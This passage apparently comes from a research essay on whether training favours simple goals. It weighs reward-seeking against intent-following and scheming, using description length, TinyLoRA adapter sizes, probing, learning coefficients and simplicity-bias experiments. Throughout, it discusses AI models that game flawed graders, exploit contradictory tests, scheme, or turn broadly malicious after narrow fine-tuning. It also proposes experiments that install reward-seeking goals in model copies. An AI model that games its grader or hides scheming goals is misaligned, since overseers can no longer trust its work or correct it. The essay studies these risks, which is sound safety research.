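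With the same constant, a difference between two goals must exceed 600 bits to guarantee that changing the language won't reverse it. The toy patchwork of a thousand habits, at 16,000 bits against 16, is far above that threshold. The intent-follower's list of 200 exceptions, at 1,409 bits, is also above it, though a long enough interpreter would raise the threshold past that figure. The 50-bit pointer and the schemer's 9-bit saving are below it.

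Some people expect the choice of language to matter less than this, because they think simplicity is an objective property that every reasonable measure tracks imperfectly. Carlsmith calls this "simplicity realism". He grants that different measures often agree, but notes that the agreement could have many explanations and doesn't want to assume the view.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Proving that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Compression can therefore give only an upper limit. If the best compressed versions of two goals take 900 and 950 bits, the second goal might still be the simpler one.

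The measure also ignores running time. For example, a chess network with a billion weights might learn entirely by playing against itself. The shortest program that reproduces its play may be the few thousand lines of code that trained it, followed by an instruction to run the result. This program is short, but it describes how the network was trained and may contain nothing that corresponds to a goal inside the network.

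### Parameters, and probability under another name

Parameter simplicity measures how simple an algorithm is by counting the parameters the network uses to encode it, so the network doesn't have to be rewritten in another language. Carlsmith often prefers this measure because the limited number of weights is a real constraint on training. He leaves open how to count the parameters.

One way is to measure how far a network can be compressed, for example by rounding its weights to fewer digits, before its performance drops by a chosen amount, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes. A network that has memorised its data, using a large share of its weights, should tolerate less rounding than one that has found a general solution with few weights.

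To compare goals this way, an investigator would compress a reward-seeker and an intent-follower until each stopped pursuing its goal. Both models would probably lose some coding skill too, since most of their weights store knowledge they share. The investigator would need a way to separate the goal from everything else.

A network's goal may be hard to find by looking at its weights. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave their raw weights to a classifier, which failed to identify the task each network had learned. The paper concludes that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal. This is a good reason not to expect a network to store its goal in one visible place. It is a weaker objection to comparing copies of a single pretrained model,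 since an investigator can subtract the starting weights and look only at the change.

The third meaning of "simple", which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, doesn't require measuring the network. If one training run in a thousand produced a reward-seeker, establishing that a given run will produce one would take about ten bits. Calculating that figure requires already knowing how often training produces reward-seekers, which is the circularity Belrose and Pope object to.

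### Goals written in a formal language

Another approach is to write the goal down and measure the written description. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) treats goals as short programs that read a record of what someone did and return a score. The researchers asked people to invent playful single-player games, wrote these games as programs, and built a system that generates new ones. Human judges couldn't tell the generated games from the human ones when both came from the same parts of the space of possible games.

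A program has a length, so this format does offer a measure. In a language with suitable commands, the two goals might be

`return grader.score(output)`

`return user.satisfaction(output)`

The two programs are almost equally long only because the language includes the commands `grader.score` and `user.satisfaction`. Without them, the first program would have to contain the tests, the rubric and the reward model, and the second would have to spell out what users want, which could take thousands of lines. The programs are descriptions conditional on the list of commands, which represents the world model.

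Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. In the account of meaning they examine most closely, a goal's meaning is a ranking of ways of behaving, and its form might be a reward function, a logical formula or a program. Different forms can have the same meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same thing, and adding suitable bonuses for intermediate steps can change every number in a reward function without changing which behaviour is best.

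The same goal can be written in forms of different lengths, so the length of the goal itself would have to be that of its shortest form in some chosen language. Some goals can't be written in a given language at all, so they have no length in that language. For example, Abel and Ho restate a theorem that, in any finite environment of the kind reinforcement learning usually assumes, there is a way of dividing behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward function based only on the latest state can express.

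Abel and Ho compare eleven goal languages in a table by how easily one can compute with them and how much they can express. They don't propose a description length, but they say it might become relevant if researchers started from preferences instead of rewards, and that it has been "somewhat absent thus far".

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) measures, in bits, how far an agent has to depart from its default behaviour to reach a goal. In one example, an agent limited to 1 bit could reach only one of two goals, but after its default behaviour changed, it could reach both within the same limit.

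Under this measure, whether reward-seeking or following intent is simpler depends on the default model. Suppose the default is an ordinary coding assistant that special-cases the number 7 once in a thousand attempts when a faulty test requires it. A reward-seeker that always does so departs from the default by log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, in each such episode. If 2% of episodes have faulty tests, the average is 0.2 bits per episode. An intent-follower barely departs from the default, so it is simpler. If the default model already cheated 85% of the time, the reward-seeker would be simpler. The measure therefore ranks a goal as simple when the default model already behaves almost as that goal requires. Because it describes behaviour, it can't show how the network stores the goal.

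### The smallest change that installs a goal

For a real network, the closest thing to the length of a pointer may be the smallest change to the weights that makes the model pursue the goal. Researchers can measure how far the weights move in total, or the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix changes. A rank-1 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers to write down, compared with about 17 million for an arbitrary change.

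Changes of this kind can be very small. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on two sets of maths problems, a rank-32 adapter, a small add-on to the frozen weights, matched the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning. The adapter amounted to less than 0.5% of the model's parameters and learned to imitate the trained model from 100 problems.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by

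UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from splitting the original matrix into its main directions, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the v's, which set how much of each fixed change to apply. With 13 of these numbers, or 208 bits at 16 bits each, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%.

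The size of the change needed depended on how the model was trained. Models that learned from written solutions reached only 83% with 13 trainable parameters and 84% with 120, and they needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match models trained with reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suspect that a model copying solutions has to store irrelevant details of the wording as well as the method. If so, the same skill can look hundreds of times more complex when a model learns it by copying. Larger models needed smaller changes. For the same total number of bits, 32-bit parameters gave better results than less precise ones.

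The 208 bits don't measure how much the model learned, since they leave out nearly everything it uses to solve the problems. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover half of a performance gap, and the idea that such training draws out abilities the model already has. In the pointer argument, a goal likewise relies on what the model already has. But these experiments concern skills, and drawing out a skill with a small change doesn't show that a goal can be specified with an equally small one.

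Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, encoded such a change explicitly. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, then trained a second copy to imitate it using TinyLoRA with 3,984 parameters, and rounded each parameter to one of five values. The second copy kept 84–97% of the first one's accuracy. The table gives the total length of the change under two codes. One uses 3 bits for every parameter, and the other uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones.

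| Skill | Shorter codes for common values | 3 bits for every dial |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3,426 bits | 12,036 bits |
| General knowledge | 3,710 bits | 12,036 bits |
| Maths | 7,726 bits | 12,036 bits |
| Database queries | 7,987 bits | 12,036 bits |

The coding adapter is less than half as complex as the maths adapter under one encoding and exactly as complex under the other. Over 80% of the coding adapter's dials sat at a single value near zero, which the first encoding uses to shorten the description and the second does not. Both encodings give valid upper bounds on the Kolmogorov complexity of the change, but the bounds for the coding adapter differ by over 8,000 bits, so the dependence on language matters in practice. The header alone, which lists the five values and identifies the rounding scheme, takes 84 bits, more than the 50 bits that Carlsmith allows for a pointer.

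The measure Zhu and colleagues use doesn't count anything they fixed in advance, including the base model, the random matrices and the places where the adapter attaches. If someone built a fixed matrix that pushed the model towards thinking about its grader, reward-seeking would need only one trained parameter. With random matrices the designer doesn't choose which changes to favour, but for any given random draw, some changes still need fewer trained parameters than others.

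The length this method measures also depends on how hard one searches for a short change. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the imitation step and trained the dials directly by reinforcement learning, the accuracy they could guarantee fell by 15% on average. A short change that works may exist even when a particular training method doesn't find it.

Zhu et al. and Morris et al. installed skills, so their figures don't show whether pursuing reward or following the user's intent would take a smaller change to the network. Following intent should take the smaller change in a model already trained as an assistant, since it has a head start, but for a model that has only had pretraining it is hard to guess.

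### Examples, probes and prompts

A simple goal might also be one that a model learns from few examples. An investigator could train copies of a model on 10, 20, 40 and more episodes and record how many episodes it takes for a model to pursue a given goal reliably. Picking one concept out of 65,536 takes at least 16 yes-or-no answers, and as Morris and colleagues point out, a single attempt with a pass-or-fail score supplies at most one such answer. Most attempts supply much less information about the goal. If the grader and the user agree in 98% of episodes, those episodes carry no information about which of the two the model should serve. The number of examples needed will therefore depend on how often the goals conflict as well as on how simple they are. This may partly explain why models learned to exploit tests so quickly in Jose and Stastny's experiment, where every test was wrong.

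Minimum-description-length probing measures how easily one can read a concept from the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes it as an improvement on ordinary probes, whose accuracy doesn't show how much effort they took to train. The newer method measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two standard ways of calculating this. One adds the probe's prediction error to a penalty on its parameters. The other predicts the labels in order, updating the probe along the way, and adds up the surprisal of each label.

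Suppose 1,000 transcripts each have a yes-or-no label. Encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If the probe predicts the first 10 labels no better than chance, they take one bit each. If the next 90 then take half a bit each and the last 900 take a tenth of a bit each, the total is 10 + 45 + 90 = 145 bits. For a concept that the network stores in a form that is harder for the probe to use, the total might be 10 + 81 + 270 = 361 bits, even if a probe trained on all 1,000 labels is equally accurate for both concepts.

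For the two goals, the labels would be "the grader gives this answer full marks" and "this answer is what the user wanted", on transcripts where the two often differ. The concept with the shorter code would be more accessible, which is probably related to how easily training could turn it into a goal. The probe can't confirm this, because a model may represent its grader very clearly without having full marks as a goal.

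The easiest measure to try is prompt length, the length of the shortest instruction that makes an unmodified model pursue a goal. "Get the highest score you can" is six words and "do what the user wants" is five. An assistant may pursue the second goal with no prompt at all. But in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 usually exploited contradictory tests until a stricter prompt told it to report them, so in that situation following the user's intent needed the longer prompt.

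The measure can't be applied to a model that doesn't follow instructions, such as the base version of Qwen 2 that Wichers and colleagues tried. Another weakness is that it depends on English vocabulary, in which "score" and "want" are short words because people use them often.

### How much room a solution has

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models whose parameters are partly redundant, measures complexity by how precisely the parameters have to be set. For example, suppose a model has two parameters that range over a square with sides of length 1, centred on zero, and an error of up to 0.0001 is acceptable.

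- If the error is w₁² + w₂², both parameters matter. The acceptable settings form a circle of radius 0.01, which covers about 0.0003 of the square. Specifying a region that small takes log₂(1/0.0003), or about 12 bits.
- If the error is w₁², the other parameter is redundant. The acceptable settings form a strip 0.02 wide, and specifying it takes about 6 bits.

The second solution is simpler because more settings of the weights produce it. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the acceptable share of the square shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose extra length, beyond that of the best possible code for the data, is

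λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where n is the number of data points and m is a whole number that also describes the shape of the region. For 10,000 data points, log₂ n is about 13, so a difference of 4 in λ is worth about 53 bits, roughly the size of the whole pointer.

In a large network, researchers estimate a local version of λ by taking small random steps around the trained weights and recording how quickly the error grows. Urdshals and colleagues did this for the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress, and when compression meant rounding the weights, the relationship was close to a straight line over much of training. They consider this a useful check on the estimates, because the true value for a large transformer (the type of network behind language models) isn't known. *Stagewise Reinforcement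 Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning and tested it on an agent in a small grid world. It replaced the error with regret, which is how much less reward a model gets than it would with the best possible behaviour.

An investigator could estimate λ for a reward-seeker and an intent-follower that score equally well, and the one with the lower λ would be the simpler model. However, the estimate covers everything the network needs to score well, and most of that is skill. A difference of 4 would be easy to miss if the whole-network estimates were large and noisy. Low λ is also close to trivial simplicity, since random weights are more likely to hit a solution with more room around it, but an investigator can estimate that room without knowing how often training reaches the solution.

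*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) argues that description length is hard to quantify for the functions that networks compute. It proposes measuring how sharply a network's output bends as the input moves gradually from one example to another, with gentler functions counted as simpler. On this measure, which of the two goals ranks as simpler would depend on the examples. If only the tests change, the intent-follower's answer stays constant and the reward-seeker's changes, while the reverse is true if only the request changes.

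### Installing both goals in copies of one model

A single experiment could combine several of these measures. It would use copies of two versions of an open-weight model, one from before assistant training and one from after. Every training prompt would contain a user's request, a description of how the answer will be scored, and two finished answers. In half of the prompts the same answer would suit both the user and the grader, and in the other half a different answer would suit each. Carlsmith asks how many parameters it takes to aim at a goal, not how many it takes to achieve it, so the model would only choose between finished answers, which keeps its skill at writing them out of the comparison.

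Each copy would learn its goal by imitation, as in Zhu and colleagues' second stage:

1. Give the model a detailed instruction to pick the answer that will score highest, and record its choices. Do the same with an instruction to pick the answer the user would want.
2. Train one copy to reproduce each set of choices without the instruction, adjusting only a few TinyLoRA dials.
3. Repeat with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 dials, and note the smallest number at which the copy matches the recorded choices in 95% of conflicts.
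4. Count only conflicts from kinds of task and kinds of grader that the copy never saw in training, so that a habit such as "prefer the answer with a special case" doesn't pass for a goal.

The problem with training the copies directly by reinforcement learning is that a copy rewarded for serving the user when its prompt described a different scoring rule could conclude that the description was false and remain a reward-seeker.

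The experiment should use at least 20 different draws of TinyLoRA's random matrices, because each draw acts as a slightly different description language. Suppose reward needs 24 dials on average and intent needs 12, which at 16 bits per dial is 384 bits against 192. If the figures for each goal vary by 400 bits from one draw to the next and neither goal consistently needs fewer bits, the difference in averages isn't evidence that intent is simpler. If intent needs fewer bits in 19 draws out of 20, the result is very unlikely to be luck, since 20 coin flips give at least 19 heads only about once in 50,000 tries.

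If Mallen's argument is right, reward should be easier to install than intent in both versions of the model, while Kirk's reply to Hubinger implies that the two should be equally easy. If assistant training provides the head start, intent should be easier to install after that training, and most of its advantage should be absent before it. To test Hubinger's argument about schemers, researchers could install a hundred arbitrary long-term goals in a third group of copies, using answers that differ in how well they serve each goal, and record which goal is easiest to install.

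The experiment also needs decoy goals, such as "pick the answer the user's manager would want" and "pick the answer a rival company would want". Because the copies learn from a model that is following an instruction, they may only learn to act as if that instruction were present. If every decoy needs about as many dials as reward or intent, the number of dials probably measures how easily the model adopts any instruction.

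## Whether training favours simpler goals

Even with a good way to measure a goal's length, the simplicity argument still depends on its third premise, that training favours the shorter of two goals that earn the same reward. The best evidence for such a bias comes from small classification networks and concerns the functions they compute. Applying it to a language model requires extrapolating from functions to goals, and from randomly initialised networks to pretrained ones.

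### Random weights favour simple functions

Suppose someone sets all of a network's weights at random and doesn't train it. The network still computes some function, and because many settings of the weights compute the same function, some functions come up more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that the common ones are simple. They started from a bound in algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions:

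P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the chance that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1 and b is 0, a function that takes 20 bits to describe comes up at most about once in a million draws, and one that takes 40 bits at most about once in a trillion. Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that the bound only describes the form a bias would take and doesn't prove that any network is biased.

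Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for a bias towards simple functions in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up repeatedly, and the researchers estimated that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning that their lists of 128 outputs compress well under a method that shortens repeated patterns, as a zip file does. Functions that could be written as smaller logical formulas also tended to be more probable.

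Those networks were untrained. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues, from the same Oxford group, studied how the bias affects what training finds. They used a type of network whose preference for simple functions weakens as its starting weights are spread more widely. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. The strongly biased networks did much better when the target function was simple, and all the networks did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half did no better than chance.

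The strength of the bias matters because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and random weights are as likely to give some function of complexity 120 as some function of complexity 20. If the probability falls as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 20, since 2^(0.1 × 100) is 1,024. Something like this happened in the weakly biased networks. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but complex functions were so numerous that they were far more likely in total, and training couldn't overcome this.

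If goals followed the same rule, the cancellation would undermine Hubinger's shortcut of comparing only the simplest model in each class. Suppose there are 2^K goals with K-bit labels, 1% of the goals at each length would suit a schemer, and each extra bit halves a goal's probability. The shortest suitable label then has about 7 bits, and every length from there up adds the same total probability to the schemers. If labels run up to 50 bits, the simplest schemer has only about 1/44 of its class's probability, so considering it alone would understate the schemers' chances by between 5 and 6 bits.

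The experiments are not direct evidence that goals follow this rule. Mingard and colleagues studied classification with correct labels and measured the bias a network has before training. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds. The strength of the simplicity bias is also partly a design choice. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adjusts it by learning new activation functions, the small formulas that each artificial neuron applies to its input, for tasks where a preference for simple functions might hurt performance.

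### Could the bound be true of anything?

Carlsmith suspects that the theory behind these results is close to empty. He discusses the Levin bound, a related result with the same form as the formula above. As he understands it, the proof gives short codes to whichever functions random weights are likely to produce, which can be done with any distribution. For example, if four functions have probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, a code can give them 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. If random weights produced a function whose outputs look like coin flips half the time, that function would get the one-bit code, and the bound would still hold. "Simple" would then just mean "likely", which is the circularity that Belrose and Pope object to. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't looked into the result in depth, and that researchers in the field say it isn't trivial.

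This objection doesn't apply to the experiments, because they measure simplicity by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which doesn't depend on the network. Random weights could have mostly produced functions that compress badly, but they didn't. For the same reason, Carlsmith finds these results more substantive than the bound. So the claim that small networks are biased toward simple functions rests mainly on experiments, and how well it generalizes depends on how closely other networks and tasks resemble those tested.

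### From functions to goals

The prime-number example fits the setup of the Oxford experiments. Seven yes-or-no inputs can encode the numbers from 0 to 127, so `is_prime` on those numbers is one of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The version that returns False for 7 is the same function with one exception, and specifying which of the 128 inputs is the exception takes 7 bits. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, random weights should produce the correct version up to 128 times as often as the corrupted one.

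A network that recognises primes has no goals, so this result does not directly support the intent-follower. A language model computes a function from whole prompts to whole answers. If the grader agrees with the user on every training prompt, a reward-seeker and an intent-follower give equally good answers on those prompts, and a preference for simple functions can separate them only through their answers to other prompts. Finding out which behaves more simply on those other prompts would require compressing two enormous tables of answers that nobody has written down. The preference therefore favours a short goal only if short goals produce simple behaviour. That link is weak for reward-seeking, because "get high reward" is short but the behaviour it produces depends on every quirk of every grader.

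Carlsmith adds that the usual explanation for simplicity bias doesn't apply to goals. Training methods that prefer simple hypotheses about facts succeed partly because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But there is no true goal for a model to discover. A training process that preferred simple goals would be like a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality, out of habit from subjects where there are facts.

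A defender of the simplicity argument could answer that a bias toward simple functions is enough. In random networks, this bias comes from how weights translate into functions, which is the same whether a function describes the world or steers the model's choices. This reply seems right, though limited. Carlsmith's point removes one reason to expect simple goals, but it doesn't show that a network's goals would differ in this respect from other things it learns.

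Pretraining is a bigger obstacle. Random weights essentially never produce a model that writes working code, so the chance of finding a reward-seeker among random networks hardly matters. The pretrained model's existing tendencies are a more relevant starting point. If it would reason about its grader in one attempt out of a thousand, reinforcement learning begins about 10 bits away from a model that always does so, however long the goal's description is. Reinforcement learning also differs from the Oxford experiments because it can strengthen only what the model tries, whereas the networks in those experiments received the right answer for every training example.

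Even for plain classifiers, an apparent preference for simple features can come from the data. In the talk he posted as evhub, Hubinger describes training a network on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another, then swapping the colours. He says the network always sorts by colour and attributes this to its inductive biases. Turner objected in the comments that image classifiers rely on surface features because developers usually train them on small random crops, which contain no whole shapes. With larger crops, he says, networks reliably learn shapes. Hubinger replied that the data and the bias are both essential, so neither can matter "more". Turner's objection still limits what one can conclude about the bias from a single training setup.

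### Simple habits first, complicated ones later

In a 2022 experiment, Rohin Shah and colleagues rewarded a reinforcement learning agent for chopping down trees on a small grid, in one run without resets. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best strategy keeps seven or eight alive. At first the agent tended to chop whatever trees it could reach. Later it chopped only when more than six remained. The pattern seems to hold across the 256 copies the researchers ran.

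The agent learned the simple habit first, but training removed it because it reduced reward. In another gridworld, an agent collected apples for reward and shields to protect itself from monsters. Training episodes were short and always included monsters. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields after they had destroyed every monster. The rule "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples" would have worked better there, but it earned about the same reward during training, so nothing pushed the agent towards it.

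Elliott and colleagues give a theory of when a simple strategy gives way. Their agent is a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid that has to reach a piece of cheese, which lies in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere at all in the rest. The mouse first moves up or left at random. It then heads for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it can, and finally it goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. At each change, regret drops suddenly and the estimated learning coefficient λ rises. In an idealised version of the learning process, the more complex strategy takes over after n episodes, where

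n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

Suppose a reward-seeker's λ is 4 higher than an intent-follower's, and the intent-follower loses one point in each of the 2% of episodes where the grader is wrong. The right-hand side is then 4 / 0.02 = 200, and the reward-seeker takes over after about 1,500 episodes. If the grader is wrong in only 0.1% of episodes, it takes about 43,000. A run with millions of episodes would pass both points early, so a moderate simplicity advantage for the intent-follower would only delay the reward-seeker's takeover. The formula ignores smaller terms, and Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between their idealised process and ordinary training is still an open problem.

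The experiment also offers some support for the third premise. Once the mouse was going straight to the cheese, its behaviour hardly changed, but the estimate of λ kept drifting down in every run. Training kept finding weights that produced the same behaviour and that count as simpler by this measure. If large models do this too, it would support the claim that training gradually removes parts a model doesn't use, such as a schemer's reasons for wanting reward. But this is a small effect in a small network, and the drift concerns how the network stores a strategy, which may have little to do with how long any goal takes to describe.

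Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a two-part code to reach a similar conclusion about learning from labelled examples. A network should move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when the complex feature shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state the feature. In their tests on partly synthetic data, networks followed the same path as the best possible two-part compressor.

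A rule adds a fixed number of bits to a description, but the number of bits it saves grows with the amount of data. In training where 1.8% of episodes have tests that contradict the request and a further 0.2% have other faults, the 100-bit rule "if the tests contradict the request, satisfy the tests" starts to shorten the total description a little before the thousandth episode. With less data, the shorter description leaves the rule out and treats the exceptions as noise. Kasetty and colleagues note that limiting the data can therefore work like a penalty on complexity and keep a network from learning complicated, unreliable cues. A flawed grader's quirks are cues of that kind, and more training on the same grader increases the number of bits saved by learning them.

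### General and narrow misbehaviour

Fine-tuning experiments on language models come closer to the question, because they start from a pretrained model and compare a general trait with a narrow one. A model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful dataset, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Description length could explain this. "Give harmful answers" fits the medical data as well as "give harmful answers about medicine" does, and takes fewer bits to specify. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026) as arguing that the broad trait is easier to induce than the narrow one.

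Li and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They fine-tuned six models on some of four harmful datasets, twelve combinations in all, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that predicted best, so single answers are probably harder to predict than a correlation of −0.73 would imply.

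Their most useful experiment for this question changed the format of the data but not its content. They rewrote the bad medical advice as code, so that a function returned the harmful recommendation, and rewrote the insecure code as a conversation in which someone asks for advice. The code versions produced less misalignment in all the models and datasets they tested, by 52.5% on average. If the model had adopted the shortest trait that fits, "give harmful answers", the format should have mattered little, since that trait is equally short in either format. But the format does change how much the training prompts have in common with ordinary questions.

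The internal changes also varied with the data. Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shift their activations in nearly the same direction, which suggested a single general trait of misalignment. Li and colleagues found this again for pairs of advice datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

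A defender of the length argument could say that the model learned a general trait, such as "give harmful answers when someone asks for advice", which covers many subjects in one format. That is possible, but the length of its description doesn't show where the trait stops. To find that out, one has to look at which prompts the model treats as similar.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such results. Its experiments at first showed that a handful of good examples could undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. When the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. An effect this sensitive to surface features of the data is weak evidence for any deep preference between general and narrow traits.

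### Favoured because it transfers

If what spreads during training depends on similarity between situations, a goal could win without being short. A toy model from 2026 makes this precise for reward-seeking. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that rely on habits suited to the task, and it uses four kinds of variable:

- Propensity, p, is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader.
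- Skill is the average reward of an attempt. It has one value, s, for attempts that reason about the grader, and another, h, for attempts that rely on habit.
- Learnability is how fast a skill improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much an update in one environment changes propensity or skill in the others.

The expected reward in an environment is ps + (1 − p)h. Training that follows the slope of this quantity pushes p up or down in proportion to

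p(1 − p)(s − h)

The push toward reward-seeking is tiny when the model almost never thinks about the grader, and it disappears when thinking about the grader brings no extra reward. Meanwhile, the model's habits improve with practice, which closes the gap between s and h, so reward-seeking has to spread before that happens.

Transfer decides many of these races. Suppose reward-seeking attempts succeed 60% of the time and stay at that level, while habits start at 40% and improve. Suppose also that a change in propensity carries over fully to every other environment, while each habit helps only in its own. Reward-seeking then reaches half of all attempts before the habits catch up only if training includes enough different environments:

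| Attempts that reason about the grader at the start | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 31 |
| 1% | about 310 |
| 0.1% | about 3,060 |

This agrees with the toy model's main result, that the rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training must be before it takes over. Simulations gave the same qualitative pattern when environments differed and transfer between them fell with distance, as long as reward-seeking had higher average skill and transferred at least as well as habits did.

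In the toy model, even a little transfer between ordinary skills can greatly limit how fast reward-seeking spreads. If each habit carries over to other environments just 1% as well as the propensity to seek reward does, reward-seeking can never spread more than 100 times as fast as it would with one environment. A model that starts at 1% needs it to spread about 310 times as fast, so no number of environments is enough. A model that starts at 10% can still reach the required speed, but it needs about 45 environments instead of the 31 it would need without transfer between habits. Skills such as debugging or careful reading surely transfer by more than 1%, but reward-seeking attempts would benefit from them too, which the toy model leaves out. The model also treats every attempt as either purely reward-seeking or purely habitual, and no one has yet checked its predictions against a real training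 run.

These equations don't include description length. A commenter on the toy model complained that it has no cost term, and length could enter through one. The commenter's intuition was that if reward-seeking works everywhere and habits are hard to learn, training should arrive at reward-seeking however rare it is at first, because it gets the same reward with less learning. But if reward-seeking only works by drawing on the habits of each environment, it gives the model more to learn without earning more reward, and training shouldn't produce it. A pointer takes far too little storage to affect the outcome when skills differ by 20 percentage points, but the habits might take enough.

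Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers across environments and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of working out what the user wants, which helps in almost every task. Transfer therefore doesn't favour the reward-seeker over the intent-follower. The gap in skill does, but only where the grader is wrong. If the grader is wrong in 2% of episodes, the gap is about 0.02 instead of 0.2, so the push towards reward-seeking is a tenth as strong at any given propensity. But an intent-follower can't close this gap with practice, because it would have to stop following intent in those episodes. The push lasts as long as training does, unless the model learns narrow exceptions that collect the missing reward or the developers fix the grader.

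### The order in which a model learns things

The toy model's result depends heavily on where training starts, which is a form of path dependence. Hubinger's description-length argument for schemers assumed low path dependence. If path dependence is high, small differences early in training lead to different final models, so we have to consider how much reward each step towards a given kind of model brings and how many steps are needed to reach it.

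He finds evidence both that training results vary from run to run and that they are consistent. When researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data, the copies performed alike on some later tests and very differently on others. Identical runs of reinforcement learning sometimes succeed and sometimes learn almost nothing. The evidence for consistency includes grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic goes a long time without any general rule and then settles on an exact algorithm. Earlier work by Mingard's group also found that the chance of training reaching a given function is close to the chance of getting it by drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data, and Mingard and colleagues report the same in their Boolean networks.

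Hubinger thought the truth could lie anywhere between high and low path dependence. For reward-seeking, the evidence for high path dependence seems more relevant. Grokking and the Oxford results come from networks that start from random weights and learn a single task. The BERT copies started from a pretrained model and were then trained further, as today's chatbots are with reinforcement learning.

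If the order matters, much depends on what a model is like when it first learns that a grader exists. Hubinger describes a path on which training perfects a model's aims before the model understands that it is in training. After that, pretending would bring no extra reward, so nothing pushes the model towards scheming. In the toy model's terms, s and h are equal and the propensity doesn't change. The same path would keep an intent-follower from becoming a reward-seeker, but only if the grader never rewards anything other than following intent.

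Kirk proposed another way the order could matter. A model's aims use the same concepts as its understanding of the world, so its aims could shift smoothly to the training objective as it learns more about how it is trained. He offered this as a reason to expect fewer schemers. But if the grader is flawed, the objective the model learns about may be what the grader scores instead of what the developers meant, and the same shift would lead to reward-seeking.

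Every test in Jose and Stastny's runs was wrong, so the runs can't show how long the head start from assistant training lasts under an ordinary grader. To find out how much the order of training matters, developers could use a grader that is wrong only occasionally. They could train several copies with assistant training first and several with the two stages mixed together, give every copy the same total data, and compare how often each one sides with the grader when the grader and the user disagree.

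## What "reward" means when a grader has many parts

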